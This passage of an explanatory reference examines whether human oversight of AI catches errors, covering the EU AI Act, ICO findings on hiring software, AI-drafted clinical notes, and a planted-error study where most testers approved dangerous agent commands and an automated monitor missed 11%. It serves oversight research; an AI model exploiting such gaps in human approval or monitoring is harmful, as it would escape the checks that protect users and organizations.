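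These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies technical standards before the duties apply, and experts are still working on those standards.

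Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias but doesn't explicitly require them to reduce it. A provider might only add a paragraph about overreliance to the manual, which would probably achieve little. Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. In the autocomplete experiments, warnings did not reduce the shift in people's opinions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading, in which providers must take steps to make automation bias less likely because the Act requires oversight to be effective.

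Providers also don't control everything that causes automation bias. The organization that uses the system decides how many cases each person reviews and how much time they get. A hospital could buy a well-designed system and then double the number of scans each radiologist has to read. The organization must assign competent, trained people with the authority to intervene, but its duties don't mention automation bias.

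*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that Article 14 requires someone who can override the system, not just someone who is present. This is an improvement, but a radiologist who can override the AI won't do so if they never notice its mistake. Compliance checks can miss this problem too. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests questions for employers, such as whether overseers know the risks of automation bias and how they learn to interpret the AI's output. An employer could answer both well without knowing what share of the AI's unfair rankings its staff catch.

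The Act sets its strictest requirements for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border agencies. If each person independently caught half of all false matches, only a quarter would get past both. But two people who have seen the same AI match are likely to miss the same errors. Green describes evidence that London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. If both reviewers overtrust the system in this way, the second will catch few of the errors the first missed.

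### Hiring decisions and "meaningful" involvement

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to this rule. The UK replaced its version of the rule in February 2026 with rules that allow more automation but require safeguards, as *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) explains. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

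The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, examined how employers use software that scores job applicants. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought the software only supported their managers' decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using it to make solely automated ones. In one case study, the software labels candidates green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review every candidate, but studies the green ones first and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button.

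This manager may think carefully about the green candidates but give almost no thought to a good applicant whom the software wrongly labels red. If asked whether they reviewed the applications carefully, the manager could honestly say yes, based on the ones they remember.

### Signing notes that AI wrote

Doctors increasingly use AI that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then reviews and signs. The signature is supposed to mean that the note is right. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six published evaluations of these tools in real clinics. Five measured both efficiency and clinicians' satisfaction, but none of the six reported measuring effects on clinicians' reasoning.

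In the limited research on errors, AI-written notes often left things out and became less accurate as appointments got more complex. A doctor who was in the room has a good chance of noticing a missing symptom, at least while they remember the conversation. According to Ekstrom, it is still an open question whether doctors accept the notes too readily.

The time savings leave little room for careful review. Ekstrom cites a report that more than 7,000 doctors at Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, saved nearly 16,000 hours in total over ten weeks. That is at most about 14 minutes per doctor per week on average, though doctors who used the tool heavily may have saved much more. For a doctor who writes 80 notes a week, spending ten more seconds on each would use up almost all of that time. Reduced burnout may justify the tool anyway, but a hospital that promises both large time savings and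 thorough review should measure both.

### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents that work on a user's computer often ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks.

The 97% figure proves little by itself. If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users may also have rejected some safe plans because they wanted something else.

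Anthropic's planted-error test is better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and in each session the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

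Anthropic was promoting the automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and they might have been more careful with their own files. The catch rate also needs to be compared with how often people reject safe commands. If the testers rejected ordinary requests as often as users do (3%), their discrimination score would have been about 11 points, close to the scores of many participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

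Adding the testers to the automated check would have helped very little. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Together they would have blocked 89.6% of all dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business depends on. People may well look more carefully at a few important actions than at hundreds of routine ones, but this study didn't test that.

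Annotators who compare AI responses for training also oversee AI, and those in Wu's experiment rarely objected when their choices were secretly swapped. An annotator's careless choice can do more damage than a careless approval, because a company may use the choice to shape how a model answers many other people.

### Do the four steps hold?

The first step is nearly true by definition if the person's job is to catch errors, but overseers can also help in other ways. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces harm, including by taking over when the AI fails. A pilot can prevent harm by taking the controls after a warning light comes on, and a person can do so by hearing a rejected applicant's appeal, even if neither detected the fault themselves. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but these actions don't help with an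 error that nobody has noticed.

Overseers can also introduce new errors, so catching some of the existing ones is not enough. Green describes US judges who frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. They often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and doctors overseeing AI in the cardiology trial identified most of its hallucinations. Green's evidence also predates today's language models. It is a reason not to assume that oversight works, but it can't establish how well a particular team oversees a particular system now.

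Newer rules weaken the second step a little. The ICO looked at how managers treated candidates, not only whether a manager was involved. The word "effectively" in the AI Act could also support a demand for evidence. But Laux and Ruschemeier expect automation bias to be hard to prove in court, since a single decision rarely shows it. They think courts would have to rely on experts, who might look at time stamps for signs of inattention. A doctor who signed 40 notes in four minutes can't have read them properly, but a time stamp of two hours wouldn't prove that the doctor had read them, since he or she may have been on the phone.

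Green discusses a court case that shows why the third step matters. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen a risk score from an algorithm called COMPAS. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence partly on the grounds that the judge "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score. That might have been true, but nobody had measured how much of the decision came from the judge's own judgment, and a single case can't show what would have happened without the score. Green cites research suggesting that judges and others often change how they decide in response to an algorithm without realizing it.

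However, what people say about their own checking is not worthless. In several of the studies described earlier, people readily admitted that they had leaned on the AI. A doctor who says "I don't really read these notes" is probably telling the truth, and the hospital should act on it. It is the assurance that they do read them that needs support from other evidence. (The employers in the ICO's review were mistaken about their managers, which doesn't show that the managers were mistaken about themselves.)

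If all three steps hold, the fourth follows for any organization that has no evidence beyond its compliance with the rules. An organization with good audits might know that its oversight works, but it would know this from the audits rather than from compliance.

### When the AI is better than its overseer

Green points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people do, yet ask those same people to check the predictions. As the insurance example showed, always deferring to a better AI can produce nearly the best possible results, so an overseer who approves everything may be doing no harm.

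In that case, the organization should say that the decision is automated. The ICO lets employers either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the decision is solely automated and provide safeguards, including human intervention and a way to contest the result. Green would also let tested algorithms make most decisions that require little discretion, though probably not decide prison sentences.

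A right to human review is more honest than a token signature, but as Green notes, it puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, and many won't know that they can ask for a review. A rejected applicant, for example, rarely finds out that the software misread their résumé.

### Oversight that doesn't need everyone to be vigilant

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports as they come in. Developers look for patterns across thousands of reports and retrain the system if it gets worse. Compliance staff make sure the hospital meets its legal obligations. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, so it matters that the second and third layers can catch problems even if the radiologist has stopped checking.

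Random audits can reveal a rise in AI errors even if the people checking the AI's work approve everything. Suppose an insurer has experts re-examine 200 randomly chosen claims a month. If the AI's error rate rose from 1% to 5%, perhaps after a software update, the experts would find about ten errors a month instead of two, and the insurer would learn about the problem within weeks.

Audits still depend on human judgment, but they need only a few people, so the insurer can give each of them more time. These auditors should decide each claim before seeing the AI's decision, or they could develop the same habits as the handlers. Audits protect future customers better than past ones. In facial recognition, for example, the police may already have arrested someone by the time an expert finds a false match.

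Green's alternative to human oversight would require a government agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it as planned. Researchers would test the oversight arrangement on members of the public in a lab, then on the professionals who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would review the agency's case, and the agency would keep monitoring the system after approval.

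This is a good way to find out whether people catch errors before anyone relies on their oversight. But it would be slow, and a city council may be no better than the agency at judging whether the tests were sound. Private companies, which provide most ambient AI, have no equivalent of a city council.

### What rules based on evidence could require

The technical standards for the AI Act could require evidence that people catch errors. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards at least refer to the latest research on automation bias. The provider controls the interface, so it could test the system on typical users before selling it. The organization using the system could then test its own staff, since it controls their workload.

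| Requirement | What it would achieve | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported catch rates | Shows whether overseers find errors and leave correct outputs alone | Planting errors safely, or re-examining many cases |
| Regular unaided practice | Shows whether people could take over, and may preserve their skill | Slower work, or staff time for exercises |
| Fewer, more consequential approvals | Saves people's attention for important decisions | Software decides what people never see |
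| Random audits | Shows how many errors get through | Experts' time, and errors that come to light too late |

A catch rate could be badly misleading on its own. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. The overseer catches half of the errors but also wrongly reverses 2% of the 980 correct decisions, or about 20. The final decisions then contain about 30 errors (10 + 20), more than the AI made alone. Organizations should therefore also report how often their staff reverse correct decisions.

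Organizations that don't want to plant errors could have experts compare the AI's original outputs with the final decisions. This takes far more work, because if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, experts would need to re-examine about 1,000 cases to find 50 errors. If overseers had caught ten of them, the estimated catch rate would be 20%, give or take 11 percentage points. Planting 50 errors would give about the same precision, but software would have to remove any error planted in a clinical note before the note reached the patient's record.

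Neither method works well when people disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider sets a fairness threshold that the selection rate for women should be at least 80% of the rate for men. If the software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, below the threshold. But the employer could still reasonably consider the process fair, since selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. An overseer who accepts the list therefore hasn't clearly missed an error.

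Unaided practice is most useful where people may have to take over from the AI, but it could also lead doctors to miss growths that they would have found with AI. If doctors found growths in 30% of patients without AI and 35% with it, a clinic that did 100 of its examinations a month without AI would miss growths in about five more patients a month. Practicing on old recordings would avoid this, but doctors may search a recording less carefully than a real patient. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether AI weakens doctors' skills at all, so nobody knows yet how much practice would be enough.

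The easiest improvement for agents may be to request approval less often. A developer who gives five seconds to each of 200 requests a day spends about 17 minutes on them. With ten requests, the same time would allow 100 seconds for each. But something has to screen the other 190, and the automated check in Anthropic's test missed 11% of the dangerous commands, so organizations would have to test the screening too.

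Regulators could also require tests of the AI itself. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) used 3,000 simulated requests to measure whether 25 AI models supported people's control over their own lives. In some requests, a user asked the AI to make an important decision, such as whether to quit a job, and the AI scored well if it left the decision to the user. The models' overall support for human agency was low to moderate. Such tests are cheap and put no pressure on staff, but they don't measure what people do after the AI responds. A user given a careful list of pros and cons could still choose whichever option came first.

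#### Testing staff without spying on them

Catch rates could give employers a new reason to watch their staff. Employers could also repeat the mistake Green describes in Detroit, where leaders blamed the people at the bottom. A claims handler with 300 files a day will probably miss more errors than one with 50, and the employer sets the workload. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

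Rules could limit this by requiring hospitals to report results for whole departments, along with the time people had for each case, and by banning the use of individual results in discipline. But a department's average can hide one doctor who never reads anything. A hospital might reasonably want to know about that doctor, and could offer private feedback or check a larger sample of their notes before treating the behavior as misconduct.

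### Could individual dependence add up?

Some researchers think that dependence on AI could gradually weaken people's influence over society. Sturgeon and colleagues cite several versions of this concern, including Kulveit and colleagues' argument about "gradual disempowerment". According to that argument, governments and companies respond to people's needs partly because they depend on people's work and judgment. If AI replaces both, governments and companies may have less reason to respond.

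Unnoticed offloading could make such a change harder to see. Officials in 1,000 towns might use the same AI to draft their budgets, read the drafts, change a few figures and believe that the priorities are their own. If they had worked without the AI, their mistakes and biases would have differed and partly canceled out. Instead, a slant in the AI could push all 1,000 budgets in the same direction, while the official records showed a person in charge of each.

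This is conjecture, because the studies in this reference followed individuals, often for less than a day, and none showed that many small dependencies add up to a loss of political or economic influence. People may delegate routine work and give more attention to decisions they care about. Towns may use different AI systems, and voters can object to a budget no matter how officials wrote it.

Researchers could look for early signs by randomly varying an AI's harmless recommendations to many offices and repeating the test every year. If officials' decisions followed the recommendations more closely each year but they reported no change in their own influence, the conjecture would be more plausible.
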